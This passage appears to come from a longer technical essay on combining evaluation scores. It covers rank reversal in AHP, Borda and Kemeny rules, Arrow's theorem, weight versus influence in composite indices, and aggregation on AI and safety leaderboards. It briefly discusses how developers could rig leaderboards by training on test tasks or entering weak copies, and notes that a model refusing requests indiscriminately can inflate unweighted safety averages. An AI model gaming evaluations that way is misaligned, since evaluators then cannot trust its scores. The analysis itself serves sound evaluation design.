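Operations researchers have argued about such reversals since 1983, starting with those in the Analytic Hierarchy Process (AHP), a decision method developed by Thomas Saaty. The user compares options in pairs on each criterion, and the method turns the answers into scores that add up to 1 on that criterion, then takes a weighted sum across criteria. Belton and Gear (1983) showed in *On a short-coming of Saaty's method of analytic hierarchies* that adding an option could reverse the order of the existing ones, even if the new option was a copy of one of them.

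The effect appears with P, Q and R when we divide each score by the total for its dimension. Q's composite is then 0.506 and P's is 0.494. Adding an exact copy of Q puts P ahead, 0.338 to 0.331. The copy raises the fairness total by 64% and the welfare total by only 38%, so it shrinks differences in fairness more than differences in welfare.

Belton and Gear proposed dividing each score by the best score on that criterion rather than by the total, so that copies have no effect. According to *The Rank Reversal Problem in Multi-Criteria Decision Making* (de Farias Aires and Ferreira, 2018), Saaty and his colleague Luis Vargas objected that this version could also reverse rankings. Belton and Gear replied that Saaty and Vargas had misread them, because the weights were supposed to change along with the scale.

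The example with S supports both sides. R has zero on both dimensions, so dividing by the best score gives the same numbers as min–max, and adding S reverses the order of P and Q, as Saaty and Vargas would expect. Doubling the weight on fairness relative to welfare, to match the doubled scale, puts Q ahead of P again, 0.533 to 0.524, but S beats both with 0.667. S was therefore the best policy at the evaluator's original exchange rate, and the rescaling hid this.

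Critics regard reversals as a defect. Fedrizzi, Giove and Predella say they clearly contradict the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, the principle that the order of two options should not depend on a third. They also cite Jonathan Barzilai, who considers AHP's normalisation a mathematical error. Critics on his side favor multiplying scores instead of adding them, which prevents this kind of reversal for the reason given above.

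Saaty and Vargas defended rank reversal in their 1984 paper *The Legitimacy of Rank Reversal*, and Vargas later argued that people's real preferences behave this way too. *Some Comments on Saaty's AHP* takes a middle position, that reversals do not invalidate the method but users have to identify the situations it suits. De Farias Aires and Ferreira reviewed 130 papers on the subject, 99 of them about AHP, and called the debate unresolved.

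Whether a new policy should change the order of the others seems to depend on what the score is for. If S achieves a fairness score of 14, a 7 looks less impressive than it did, and a score that compares policies with the best available should reflect this. An exact copy of Q adds no such information. Testing S also doesn't change how many families lose their money under P, so an evaluator who reports how much good or harm a policy does has little reason to let the other policies on the list affect the order.

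### Combining ranks instead of scores

If each dimension contributes only an order, from best policy to worst, units and zero points no longer matter. *What are the best systems?* (Colombo, Noiry and colleagues, 2022) recommends this for language benchmarks. In its simulations, the more the results of one task were rescaled, the more the ranking by mean score was disrupted, but a ranking built from ranks did not change.

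The simplest such rule is the *Borda count*. With three policies, the best on each dimension gets 2 points, the next gets 1 and the worst gets 0. The policy with the most points wins. For the previous section's policies, A gets 4, C gets 3 and B gets 2. Many AI leaderboards use the mean win rate, which is the share of comparisons with other models that a model wins. If there are no ties, it gives the same order as the Borda count.

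The *Kemeny rule* is the equal-weight version of the remedy for cycles from the previous section. It picks the order that disagrees with the dimensions on the fewest pairs of policies. Here that order is A, C, B, with three disagreements. The best order is hard to find when there are many policies, because three policies have 6 possible orders but ten have more than 3.6 million. No known efficient method always finds the best one, so Colombo and colleagues use the Borda count as an approximation.

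Ranks solve the problem of units, but they make the problem of newcomers worse. Suppose the developer of C enters two weaker versions of it:

| Policy | Welfare | Harm avoidance | Fairness | Borda points, three policies | Borda points, five policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.25 | **4** | 8 |
| B | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 2 | 8 |
| C | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 3 | **9** |
| D | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.60 | – | 4 |
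| E | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.55 | – | 1 |

C dominates both D and E, so nobody would choose either. But D and E rank between C and A on fairness, which widens C's lead over A by two points. They rank last on the other two dimensions, so the gap between A and C doesn't change there. C therefore moves from second place to first without improving.

The same thing happens with real models. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) compared language models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, using several metrics reported by the HELM benchmark suite. For world history, they ranked 15 models by their average rank on accuracy, speed and answer length. When they added Llama 2, which was less accurate than all 15, Claude 3 Opus fell from third to fifth, behind two models it had previously outranked. They found such flips in 44 of the 57 subjects.

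Some voting rules change their rankings less often than others when a new system is added. Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022) propose eight rules to replace the average score in *Vote'n'Rank*. To test their stability, they started a leaderboard with two randomly chosen systems, added others one at a time, and counted how often an addition changed the ranking. The table shows averages over 50 runs on two sets of language tests, GLUE with 30 systems and SuperGLUE with 22.

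| Rule | What it counts | Changes on GLUE | Changes on SuperGLUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | Average score | 0 | 0 |
| Copeland | Rivals beaten on most tasks, minus rivals lost to | 2.8 | 0.9 |
| Minimax | Worst defeat by any rival | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Plurality | First places | 5.3 | 2.0 |
| Borda | Points for position on each task | 8.0 | 5.4 |
| Dowdall | 1 for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on | 9.1 | 4.2 |

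Plurality and minimax are steady partly because they leave so many systems tied. The mean scores zero because Rofin and colleagues averaged the original results without rescaling them to the systems present. Adding a system doesn't affect a mean on a fixed scale, but the choice of units does. The Borda count doesn't depend on the units, but adding a system can change how it orders the others.

### Arrow's theorem, with dimensions as voters

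No rule based only on ranks can avoid the problem completely. Kenneth Arrow proved this for elections in 1950. In the version that Gordienko and colleagues use, the dimensions are the voters and the policies are the candidates. With at least two dimensions and three policies, no rule can turn the rankings on each dimension into one overall ranking and meet all of these conditions:

- It works for every possible combination of rankings.
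- If every dimension ranks one policy above another, so does the overall ranking.
- The order of two policies depends only on how each dimension orders those two.
- No single dimension always decides the result.

The third condition is the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which both the Borda count and the Kemeny rule violate. Pairwise majority, the equal-weight version of the Condorcet-type rule in the previous section, satisfies it but can produce a cycle:

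| Dimension | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare | X | Y | Z |
| Harm avoidance | Y | Z | X |
| Fairness | Z | X | Y |

X beats Y on welfare and fairness, Y beats Z on welfare and harm avoidance, and Z beats X on harm avoidance and fairness. Whichever policy the evaluator picks, another is better on two of the three dimensions. With three policies and three dimensions, 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings (about 6%) produce a cycle like this.

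Gordienko and colleagues found a real cycle in the results for formal logic. GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and answer length, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on speed and answer length. They searched through sets of three metrics and found cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects.

Welsch points out that independence matters little if the list of things to rank never changes. But it matters a great deal for monitoring over time. A developer might compare each new version of a system only with the previous one, and release it if it is better on two of three dimensions. Every release could pass this test, and the third version could still be worse than the first on two of the three.

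Arrow's theorem does not apply to rules that use the size of the differences between scores. An equally weighted arithmetic mean on fixed scales breaks the third condition as worded above, because it counts the size of each difference as well as its direction. But it meets the other three, and adding or removing a third policy never changes the order of two others. This works only if the scales are meaningful. Ebert and Welsch showed that when every dimension has an arbitrary unit and an arbitrary zero, a single dimension has to decide everything, which makes it a dictator in Arrow's sense. To escape Arrow's result by using scores, an evaluator must be able to defend a view of how much welfare a given amount of fairness is worth.

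### Diversity against stability

In *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, Zhang and Hardt (2024) measured how much this matters for AI leaderboards. They defined a benchmark's diversity as how much the order of the models differs between its tasks, and its sensitivity as how much changes that should be irrelevant can alter the overall ranking.

To make an irrelevant change to benchmarks that average scores, Zhang and Hardt replaced some of a task's correct answers with random ones. This shrinks the gaps between models on that task but should preserve their order, so it works like a change of scale. They searched for the mixture of such changes that disturbed the overall ranking most. For benchmarks that use win rates, they tried to reorder the top 20% of models by adding models from the other 80%.

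The more diverse benchmarks were more sensitive. For the seven that average scores, the correlation between diversity and sensitivity was 0.96 when sensitivity was measured as the share of pairs of models that swapped places, and 0.77 when it was measured as the largest move by a single model. For the 11 that use win rates, the correlations were 0.61 and 0.50. The Open LLM Leaderboard, which mixes science questions, mathematics and common sense, was among the most diverse, and 54% of its pairs could swap, compared with 11% on GLUE, where the tasks are much more alike.

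These are worst cases, since the search could randomise up to 99% of the answers in some tasks. But when it had to leave at least half the answers in every task unchanged, it could still move one model on the Open LLM Leaderboard by 45% of the ranking's length.

These benchmarks measured abilities rather than values, but the reason for the trade-off applies to both. If all the dimensions rank the policies in the same order, rescaling one of them cannot change the combined ranking. Evaluators measure welfare, harm avoidance and fairness separately because the three can rank policies differently, and those differences make a composite score sensitive to scale.

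### When rankings have enough structure

*Beyond Arrow* is partly a reply to this pessimism. Gordienko and colleagues argue that the first of Arrow's conditions is too strong, because real metrics do not produce every possible combination of rankings. If the combinations that do occur have the right structure, majority comparisons give a consistent ranking and satisfy the other three conditions.

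The best-known structure is *single-peakedness*, which means that the evaluator can line up the policies, perhaps from most cautious to most permissive, so that the score on each dimension peaks at one point and falls in either direction from it. Of any three policies, the middle one is never the worst on any dimension. In a cycle, each of the three is worst on one dimension, so cycles cannot occur. An odd number of dimensions also rules out ties.

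The results for questions about human ageing have this structure. A later version of GPT-4 was the most accurate, GPT-3.5 was the fastest, and an earlier version of GPT-4 ranked first on answer length and second on the other two metrics. The earlier GPT-4 beat each rival on two of the three metrics, so a user who needs one model has a clear choice.

Gordienko and colleagues tested 83 sets of models with 42 sets of metrics on all 57 subjects, which gave 198,702 cases. Majority comparisons produced a consistent ranking in 93.65% of them, compared with 66.64% for random rankings of the same size. However, four of the six metrics were slightly different measures of accuracy. With three accuracy metrics, the ranking was always consistent. With one accuracy metric and two efficiency metrics, it was consistent in 80.84% of cases, and only 39.79% were single-peaked. Welfare, harm avoidance and fairness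 are more like this mixed set, so the lower figures are probably a better guide.

Another collection, OpenML, had less structure. Only 4 of its 80 datasets met any of the conditions that guarantee a consistent ranking, although 40 had one. In another 21, one model beat every other model, but there was a cycle among the rest. The other 19 had no clear winner, though in 18 of them the method could still narrow the models to a shortlist. Checking for cycles takes little effort, so evaluators can do it before assuming that a majority ranking exists.

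### How hard each rule is to game

The choice of rule also affects how easily a developer can cheat. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) calculates, for each model on a leaderboard, the smallest number of tasks its developer would have to train on to put it first. The paper assumes that training on a task's test data gives a perfect score on that task and changes nothing else. The table shows the median across 22 models for MMLU and across 4,507 models for BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 24 reasoning tasks.

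| Rule | MMLU subjects needed | BIG-Bench Hard tasks needed |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 16 of 57 (28%) | 13 of 24 (54%) |
| Median score | 23 (40%) | 12 (50%) |
| Pairwise majority | 29 (51%) | 12 (50%) |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) |

The mean is easy to game on MMLU because large gains on a few subjects count in full. Under the win rate, beating a rival by 50 points on a subject counts no more than beating it by one, so a model has to overtake its rivals on many subjects to raise its score much. The same difference appears among the aid agency's policies. If B's developer trains it on the fairness test and raises its fairness score from 0.65 to 1.0, B's arithmetic mean rises to 0.77 and B overtakes A for first place. Under the Borda count or pairwise majority, A would stay first, although B would move ahead if it came top on the welfare test instead.

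The medians describe a typical model, but developers whose models are already near the top are probably the most tempted to cheat, and for those models the differences between the methods are smaller. On BIG-Bench Hard, training on five tasks or fewer could move about 1% of models to first place under the mean, 0.5% under the win rate and 0.3% under pairwise majority. The calculation also covers only this way of cheating. Entering weak copies, as C's developer did above, can manipulate the win rate but not a mean on fixed scales or pairwise majority.

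According to Gordienko and colleagues, HELM began with the mean win rate because its tests used different metrics on different scales. In 2025, a newer version of the suite, HELM Capabilities, switched to the mean score, because a model's win rate depended on which other models were in the comparison and could shift with small changes in the scores.

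## Do the weights show how much each dimension counts?

If an agency gives welfare and fairness a weight of 0.5 each, most people will assume that the two count equally. But their influence on the ranking also depends on how much the policies differ on each one. Suppose the agency scores many policies on the fixed scales used earlier. Welfare has a standard deviation of 0.02, because nearly all the policies pay out about the same amount, while fairness has a standard deviation of 0.20. If the two are uncorrelated, the variance of the composite is

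0.5² × 0.02² + 0.5² × 0.20² = 0.0001 + 0.0100 = 0.0101

Fairness produces about 99% of the variance in the composite score. A policy one standard deviation above average on fairness gains 0.10 points, compared with only 0.01 for the same lead on welfare, so the composite ranks the policies almost exactly as fairness alone would.

The weights still work as exchange rates, so 0.1 of welfare still makes up for 0.1 of fairness. If the policies deliver almost the same benefit, it makes sense for fairness to determine their ranking. But a small spread in welfare scores can also result from the choice of scale. If the welfare scale ran up to $10 million a month instead of $1 million, policies that differed by hundreds of thousands of dollars would get nearly the same welfare score.

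AI leaderboards have the same problem. *What Comes Next?* (2026) tests how well 32 AI systems continue an illustrated, spoken story, and its total is the plain average of seven components. Two of them assess the text, one by automatically measuring its similarity to a reference text and the other by having language models rate it. On a scale of 0 to 10, the similarity scores run from 8.02 to 9.08 and the language models' ratings from 3.30 to 9.39. The two components have the same weight, but going from the lowest similarity score to the highest adds 0.15 to the total, while going from the lowest rating to the highest adds 0.87.

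Under other aggregation rules, a dimension's influence also depends on how high the scores are. *PRISM-VLM* (2026), a benchmark for small models that handle images and text, combines seven scores with a harmonic mean, which is the power mean with an exponent of −1. It defines a score's effective weight as its share of the composite's sensitivity to small changes:

(1/s_i²) / (1/s₁² + … + 1/s₇²)

The seven scores have equal nominal weights of 0.14, but two of them have effective weights that average 0.29 and 0.26 across 42 models. These averages change with the models tested. For the earlier policy, which scored 0.95 for welfare, 0.90 for harm avoidance and 0.25 for fairness, the same formula gives fairness 87% of the weight.

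### Counting the same thing twice

Correlation between dimensions also changes their influence, even if they all have the same spread. In *Ratings and rankings*, Paolo Paruolo, Michaela Saisana and Andrea Saltelli imagine a university dean who scores staff on publications, teaching and administrative work. All three have equal weights and equal variances. Publications are unrelated to the other two, but teaching and administration have a correlation of ρ. The squared correlations with the composite are then

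- publications: 1 / (3 + 2ρ)
- teaching and administration: (1 + ρ)² / (3 + 2ρ) each

With ρ = 0.7, this gives 0.23 for publications and 0.66 for each of the others, so a researcher could complain that teaching counts almost three times as much as publications.

When ρ = 1, the dean is measuring one thing twice, and the figures are 0.2 and 0.8. An aid agency could make the same mistake by treating wrongful cut-offs and successful appeals against them as separate dimensions. Harm would then have two thirds of the weight, although the agency might list three equal dimensions in its documents.

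A negative correlation has the opposite effect. With ρ = −0.7, the figures are 0.63 for the unrelated dimension and 0.06 for each of the other two. The two conflicting dimensions mostly cancel each other out, so the ranking depends largely on the third. This matters for AI because helpfulness and harm avoidance often conflict.

Evaluators can also weight benchmarks unequally without choosing to. If they pool the results from several benchmarks, a benchmark that contributes more results counts more. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) compared a pooled ranking of models with one that weighted the benchmarks equally. Some models changed places, particularly on the negative metrics. On the positive metrics, the model Terra had a small lead over Luna, but leaving out either of two benchmarks reversed their order.

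### How much influence does each dimension have?

A squared correlation captures only straight-line relationships. Paruolo and colleagues therefore propose a more general measure, the correlation ratio, which the statistician Karl Pearson introduced in 1905. They call it the *main effect*:

S_i = Var(E[y | x_i]) / Var(y)

Here y is the composite, x_i is the score on one dimension, and E[y | x_i] is the average composite of the policies with that score. To estimate the main effect, an analyst plots the composite against the dimension, fits a smooth curve, and divides the variance of the curve's values by the variance of the composite. The result is the average fraction by which the composite's variance would fall among policies with the same score on that dimension. In the opening example, the main effect is 0.99 for fairness and 0.01 for welfare. If the dimensions are correlated, main effects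 can add up to more than 1, as they do for the dean.

Paruolo and colleagues applied the measure to six well-known indices. For each, the table shows the pair of components with the largest mismatch between relative weight and relative main effect.

| Index | Components | Declared weights | Main effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sustainable Society Index | Sustainable use of resources; sustainable world | 2/7, 2/7 | 0.64, 0.06 |
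| Human Development Index, 2009 | School and university enrolment; income | 1/9, 1/3 | 0.81, 0.84 |
| Times Higher Education university ranking, 2008 | Employers' opinions; academics' opinions | 10%, 40% | 0.54, 0.81 |
| Shanghai university ranking, 2008 | Performance relative to size; articles in *Nature* and *Science* | 10%, 20% | 0.76, 0.88 |
| Index of African Governance | Human development; rule of law | 1/5, 1/5 | 0.50, 0.76 |
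| Human Development Index, 2010 | Life expectancy; income | 1/3, 1/3 | 0.84, 0.90 |

In the Sustainable Society Index, two components were supposed to count equally, but one had about ten times the main effect of the other. Some of the index's components were negatively correlated, by as much as −0.62. The four indicators in the 2009 Human Development Index were instead positively correlated, at between 0.70 and 0.81. They therefore ranked countries in much the same way, and enrolment had almost as much influence as income despite having a third of the weight.

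The 2010 version of the index came closest to its stated weights. The index switched to a geometric mean that year, but Paruolo and colleagues found that the three components would have been just as well balanced under an arithmetic mean, because their variances and correlations were similar.

*Weights and importance in linear aggregation*, by Saltelli, Saisana and Paruolo, rescales the main effects for the Times Higher Education ranking to add up to 100%. Employers' opinions then have 24% of the influence but 10% of the weight, while the staff-to-student ratio, the ranking's main measure of teaching, has 9% of the influence but 20% of the weight.

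Comparisons between weight and influence depend partly on how influence is defined. The main effect is based on variance, so it grows with the square of the weight. If two uncorrelated dimensions have equal spread and one has twice the weight of the other, it has four times the main effect, even if the index is working as intended. The comparison is clearer when the weights are equal, as they are for the two components of the Sustainable Society Index.

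A high main effect also doesn't show that improving a dimension would raise the composite. A dimension with no weight can have a main effect of 1 if it is perfectly correlated with the composite. *Weights and importance in composite indicators* (Becker, Saisana and colleagues, 2017) therefore splits the main effect in two. It measures how strongly the part of each dimension that the others don't predict is related to the composite, and attributes the rest of the main effect to correlation with the other dimensions. If that correlation accounts for nearly all of the main effect, changing the weight may make very little difference.

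### Why changing the weights often fails

When dimensions are strongly correlated, adjusting the weights may not give each one its intended influence unless some weights are negative. Suppose two dimensions have equal spread and a correlation of 0.9, and the evaluator wants the first to have twice the main effect of the second. Even if the first gets all the weight, its main effect is 1 and the second's is 0.9² = 0.81. Reaching a two-to-one ratio requires a negative weight on the second dimension. If the weights sum to 1, they must be about 2.13 for the first and −1.13 for the second.

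No evaluator could defend those weights, because improving on the second dimension would lower a policy's score, and a policy could rank below one that it dominates. For this pair of dimensions, non-negative weights can achieve the target only if the correlation is about 0.71 or less.

Assuming straight-line relationships, Paruolo and colleagues derived a formula for the weights that would produce any chosen set of relative influences. They applied it to all six indices except the 2010 Human Development Index, and four of the five needed at least one negative weight. The fifth, the Sustainable Society Index, needed a weight of 0.41 for "sustainable world" and only 0.16 for "sustainable use of resources" for the two to count equally.

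Becker and colleagues found the same obstacle in the Resource Governance Index, which rates how openly 58 countries manage oil, gas and minerals. Its component for reporting practices has a weight of 0.4, twice that of each of the other three, but only 30% of the total influence. For influence to match these weights, reporting would need a weight of 1.30 and one of the other components a weight of −0.46. When they allowed only positive weights, the best solution put almost all the weight on reporting and still gave it only 37% of the influence. Switching to those weights would have moved South Africa down 31 places.

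In the Good Country Index, which rates what countries contribute to the rest of the world, peace and security has a seventh of the weight but less than 2% of the influence. It is negatively correlated with the other six components, and giving it equal influence would require a negative weight.

Reweighting worked for the Water Retention Index, which measures how well European landscapes hold water. Its five indicators are only weakly correlated, and with equal weights their shares of the influence on the index ranged from 10% to 31%. Weights between 0.10 and 0.29 made the shares equal. An evaluator can correct for unequal spread fairly easily, but if the indicators are strongly correlated, there may be no acceptable set of weights. Becker and colleagues recommend using the calculated weights to diagnose an index rather than applying them blindly.

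### When safety benchmarks pull in opposite directions

Conflicts between dimensions are clear in AI safety tests. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analysed answers from 192 language models on eight benchmarks totalling 5,255 questions. Five benchmarks reward models for refusing harmful requests: AdvBench, HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, Do-Not-Answer and the Adversarial Humanities Benchmark (AHB). OR-Bench-Hard rewards them for answering harmless requests that look harmful, TruthfulQA for truthful answers, and Health-ORSC for handling health questions where the harm depends on the context.

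Item response theory is a method from human testing that separates how able a test-taker is from how hard the questions are. Here, the probability that a model passes a question is

P = σ(a(θ − b))

The model's ability is θ, the question's difficulty is b, and a measures how sharply the question separates stronger from weaker models. The function σ turns the result into a probability. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated each model's ability on each benchmark separately. They then used the 134 models with complete scores to look for underlying traits that could explain the correlations between benchmarks.

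A single "safety" trait explained only 47% of the variance in ability, while three traits explained 77%:

- **Refusal strictness:** HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB fall at one end, and OR-Bench-Hard at the other. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench have a correlation of 0.89 with each other, and correlations between −0.67 and −0.77 with OR-Bench-Hard.
- **Truthfulness:** TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer define this trait, which is almost unrelated to refusal strictness.
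- **Contextual harm:** AdvBench and Health-ORSC have a correlation of 0.58. This trait has a correlation of 0.65 with refusal strictness.

Some statistical tests supported two traits rather than three, but none supported only one. AHB and TruthfulQA, both counted as safety benchmarks, had a correlation of −0.56, so models that did well on one tended to do badly on the other. TruthfulQA is fairly noisy here. A program scored the answers by their similarity to reference answers, and when the researchers repeated the test, models typically got a different result on about a quarter of the questions.

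Fonseca Rivera and colleagues then asked which averages of these benchmarks measure something coherent. For each of seven averages, they calculated the mean correlation between the benchmarks included. They also tested how well 25 questions, chosen one at a time to suit each model, could reproduce the full average's ranking of models. The last column shows the correlation between the two rankings.

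| Benchmarks averaged | Mean correlation | Recovery from 25 questions |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, OR-Bench-Hard reversed | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| AdvBench, Health-ORSC | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Cluster of five harm benchmarks | 0.57 | 0.92 |
| Do-Not-Answer, TruthfulQA | 0.52 | 0.85 |
| All eight | 0.10 | 0.79 |
| Health-ORSC, OR-Bench-Hard, TruthfulQA | −0.16 | 0.69 |
| HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, OR-Bench-Hard | −0.18 | 0.79 |

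The averages were easier to recover when their benchmarks agreed more in direction. The rank correlation between the two columns is 0.93, although there are only seven averages and they overlap.

The first and last rows use the same three benchmarks and differ only in the direction of OR-Bench-Hard. Reversing it changes two of the three correlations from negative to positive. If the three scores have equal spread, reversing it also quadruples the variance of their average, which makes the models much easier to tell apart. In the average of all eight benchmarks, reversing OR-Bench-Hard raised recovery with 25 random questions from 0.65 to 0.82, a bigger gain than from any of the cleverer ways of choosing questions.

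However, reversing this benchmark also changes what a high score means. OR-Bench-Hard already gives higher scores for better behaviour, and the reversed version rewards models for refusing harmless requests. Consider three imaginary models:

| Model | HarmBench | SORRY-Bench | OR-Bench-Hard | Average | Average with OR-Bench-Hard reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses only harmful requests | 1 | 1 | 1 | **1.00** | 0.67 |
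| Refuses everything | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 | **1.00** |
| Answers everything | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.00 |

The reversed average measures a model's strictness well, but that makes it a poor measure of how well the model behaves. An evaluator who wants models to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones needs the original direction, even though it makes the composite harder to estimate. High recovery shows that the benchmarks measure something in common, which may not be what the evaluator values.

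The original average has a different fault: it double-counts refusals. A model that refuses everything scores twice as high as one that answers everything, because two benchmarks reward refusals and only one penalises unnecessary ones. Averaging HarmBench and SORRY-Bench first, then averaging the result with OR-Bench-Hard, would give both models 0.5. In the full set, five benchmarks reward refusing harmful requests and one rewards answering harmless ones. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues warn that a model can raise an unweighted average by refusing more requests indiscriminately, and they ask evaluators to justify their weights.

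Pooling the questions instead of averaging the benchmarks would change the weights again. After the researchers removed unusable questions, 5,067 remained, of which 1,318 came from OR-Bench-Hard. That benchmark would have 26% of the weight in a pooled score, compared with 12.5% in an average of the eight benchmarks.

### Subtracting the harm rate

A composite can also mix directions openly, by subtracting a measure on which lower is better. Kashyap, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *When the Model Said 'No Comment', We Knew Helpfulness Was Dead*, present a method for making models helpful, harmless and honest. They score the results with

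(helpfulness + honesty − harm) / 3

Each measure runs from 0 to 100, and harm is the percentage of unsafe answers, although it is labelled "Safety Score". The average subtracts harm, so it can range from (0 + 0 − 100)/3 = −33.3 to (100 + 100 − 0)/3 = 66.7. An average of 55 is therefore 83% of the highest possible score, but a reader who assumes the maximum is 100 may think it little better than mediocre.

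Using 100 minus the harm rate would add 33.3 to every average, so the scale would run from 0 to 100. The ranking would stay the same, but percentage improvements would change. Kashyap and colleagues report that their method improves on a rival method, H³Fusion, by 69%, from 30.98 to 52.47. On the scale from 0 to 100, the scores are 64.3 and 85.8, an improvement of 33%.

The mixed directions also affect missing data. The results table gives a rival method, RAHF, an honesty score of 87.44 but no figures for helpfulness or harm. Its average is 29.14, about a third of 87.44, so the calculation treats both missing figures as zero. This gives RAHF the worst possible result for helpfulness and the best possible result for harm, without evidence for either. If higher scores were better on every measure, treating missing figures as zero would still be wrong, but it would never reward a developer for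 leaving out a safety test.

### What standardising changes

Converting every dimension to z-scores (standardising) gives them all the same spread. This fixes the problem in the opening example, where each dimension would now have a main effect of 0.5. *MO-GRPO* (2025) trains language models on several rewards and standardises each one before adding them up, so that a reward with a large variance can't dominate. With K uncorrelated rewards, each then has a correlation of 1/√K with the training signal.

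Standardising does not remove correlations between measures. The dean's three measures already had equal variances, but teaching still counted almost three times as much as publications. Paruolo and colleagues add that standardising may work badly when a few results are extreme.

Standardising also changes the exchange rate between welfare and fairness. In the earlier example of setting weights from trade-offs, the agency was willing to give up $50,000 a month in benefits to lower the Gini coefficient by 0.1, which corresponds to equal weights on the fixed scales. With the same weights after standardising, 0.1 on the Gini coefficient is half a standard deviation of fairness, which is worth half a standard deviation of welfare, or $5,000 a month. The agency would now give up at most a tenth as much for the same reduction, only because the policies on its list differ little in welfare.

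Standardising the scores can change decisions. Suppose a policy pays out $20,000 a month more than average but has a Gini coefficient 0.1 higher. With equal weights, its composite is 0.03 below average on the fixed scales but well above average after standardising, because it is two standard deviations above average on welfare and half a standard deviation below on fairness. An agency that standardises is making a value judgement that a typical difference in one dimension matters as much as a typical difference in another. Someone who cares about the number of dollars or wrongful cut-offs has no particular reason to accept that judgement.

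Standardising can also amplify noise. In *What Comes Next?*, the scores for speech vary less between systems than those for text or images, and the three speech judges agreed with each other much less than the other judges did. Their rankings of the 32 systems had correlations between 0.40 and 0.73, compared with at least 0.97 for the text judges. Giving speech the same spread as text would increase the influence of the least reliable scores.

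## What happens when the dimensions depend on one another?

The correlations between safety benchmarks in the previous section compare different models. Models that refuse more harmful requests tend to refuse more harmless ones too, but this does not prove that making one particular model stricter would make it refuse more harmless requests. Testing that requires changing one dimension and measuring the effect on the others.

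### Three kinds of complementarity

Two dimensions are complements if a gain on one is worth more, or is easier to get, when the other is high. This link can come from the formula, from what people value, or from the AI system itself, and evidence for one of these links is not evidence for another.

Multiplying scores makes the dimensions complements, so a gain in one adds more when the others are high. If the composite is welfare times fairness, an extra 0.1 of welfare adds 0.09 when fairness is 0.9 but only 0.02 when fairness is 0.2. Under an arithmetic mean, the same gain always adds the same amount. An evaluator may choose to multiply for a technical reason, such as keeping rankings the same when a score's units change, without holding any view about how welfare and fairness are related.

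Complementarity in values is a view of that kind. Someone who thinks aid is worth less when it is spread unfairly could multiply the total benefit by 1 minus the Gini coefficient. In the first example, the aid agency's policy A paid out $900,000 a month with a Gini coefficient of 0.5, and policy B paid out $700,000 with a coefficient of 0.3. After the adjustment, A is worth $450,000 and B is worth $490,000.

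This product also handles a case where the separate scores conflict. When two people each have one unit of aid and one of them gets a second, the fairness score drops from 1 to 0.83, but average benefit rises from 1 to 1.5, so the product rises from 1 to 1.25. That increase matches most people's view that a change is an improvement when one person gains and nobody loses.

Complementarity in the system is a matter of cause and effect. Suppose the agency has an official check every case before the software cuts a household off. Harm avoidance rises by 0.10, but the checks cost money and cause delays, so welfare falls by 0.06 and fairness by 0.05. With equal weights, the composite changes by

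(0.10 − 0.06 − 0.05) / 3 = −0.003

Here harm avoidance trades off against the other two dimensions. Someone who looked only at the weight on harm avoidance would have missed this and predicted a rise of 0.033. If the checks had raised fairness by keeping more money with the poorest households, harm avoidance and fairness would have been complements.

### When one dimension collapses

*Component collapse*, a convenient label rather than an established term, means that one dimension falls to or near its floor, whether or not the composite also falls. For example, GLM-5's zero for historical accuracy was concealed by the arithmetic mean but pulled the geometric mean down. *GTAlign* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses similar language for the composite rather than the component, in the claim that neglecting one side of an interaction "collapses joint welfare".

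A collapse can happen in three ways. The formula can magnify the effect of a dimension that is already low, a change that improves one dimension can lower another, or training on the composite can sacrifice a dimension. The next section covers the third.

The geometric mean responds to proportional changes, so even a tiny error in a very low score can shift it substantially. A policy that scores 0.90 on two dimensions and 0.01 on the third has a geometric mean of 0.20. Raising the weak score to 0.02 lifts the geometric mean to 0.25, a gain of 26%, while the arithmetic mean rises by about half a percent. Raising one of the strong scores from 0.90 to a perfect 1.0 would lift the geometric mean by less than 4%.

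Noise in the weakest dimension can therefore decide the ranking. Suppose the weak score is the share of 100 test cases that a policy passes, and the policy's true pass rate is 1%. It has a 37% chance of passing no cases, which gives a composite of 0; a 37% chance of passing one, which gives 0.20; and a 26% chance of passing two or more, which gives at least 0.25. Two identical policies would get different composites about 69% of the time. A lucky second pass can also outweigh large differences in the other two dimensions, since a policy with scores of 0.64, 0.64 and 0.02 narrowly beats one with 0.90, 0.90 and 0.01.

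### How far do scores fall when strengths can't compensate?

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, tests this on abilities rather than values. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues had measured progress towards artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the breadth and skill of a well-educated adult, by averaging GPT-4's and GPT-5's scores in ten cognitive domains. Fourati recalculated the composite score using the generalised mean with lower exponents, then averaged the results over all exponents from −1 to 1.

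| Exponent | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (arithmetic mean) | 27% | 58% |
| 0.5 | 16% | 50% |
| 0 (geometric mean) | 0% | 16% |
| −0.5 | 0% | 0% |
| −1 (harmonic mean) | 0% | 0% |
| Average from −1 to 1 | 7% | 24% |

GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories, so its geometric mean should also be zero. It is 16% only because Fourati replaces every zero with a floor of one millionth to keep the formula from breaking down. The choice of floor affects this result more than most of the measurements do. A floor of 1% would give 39%, and a floor of one trillionth would give 4%.

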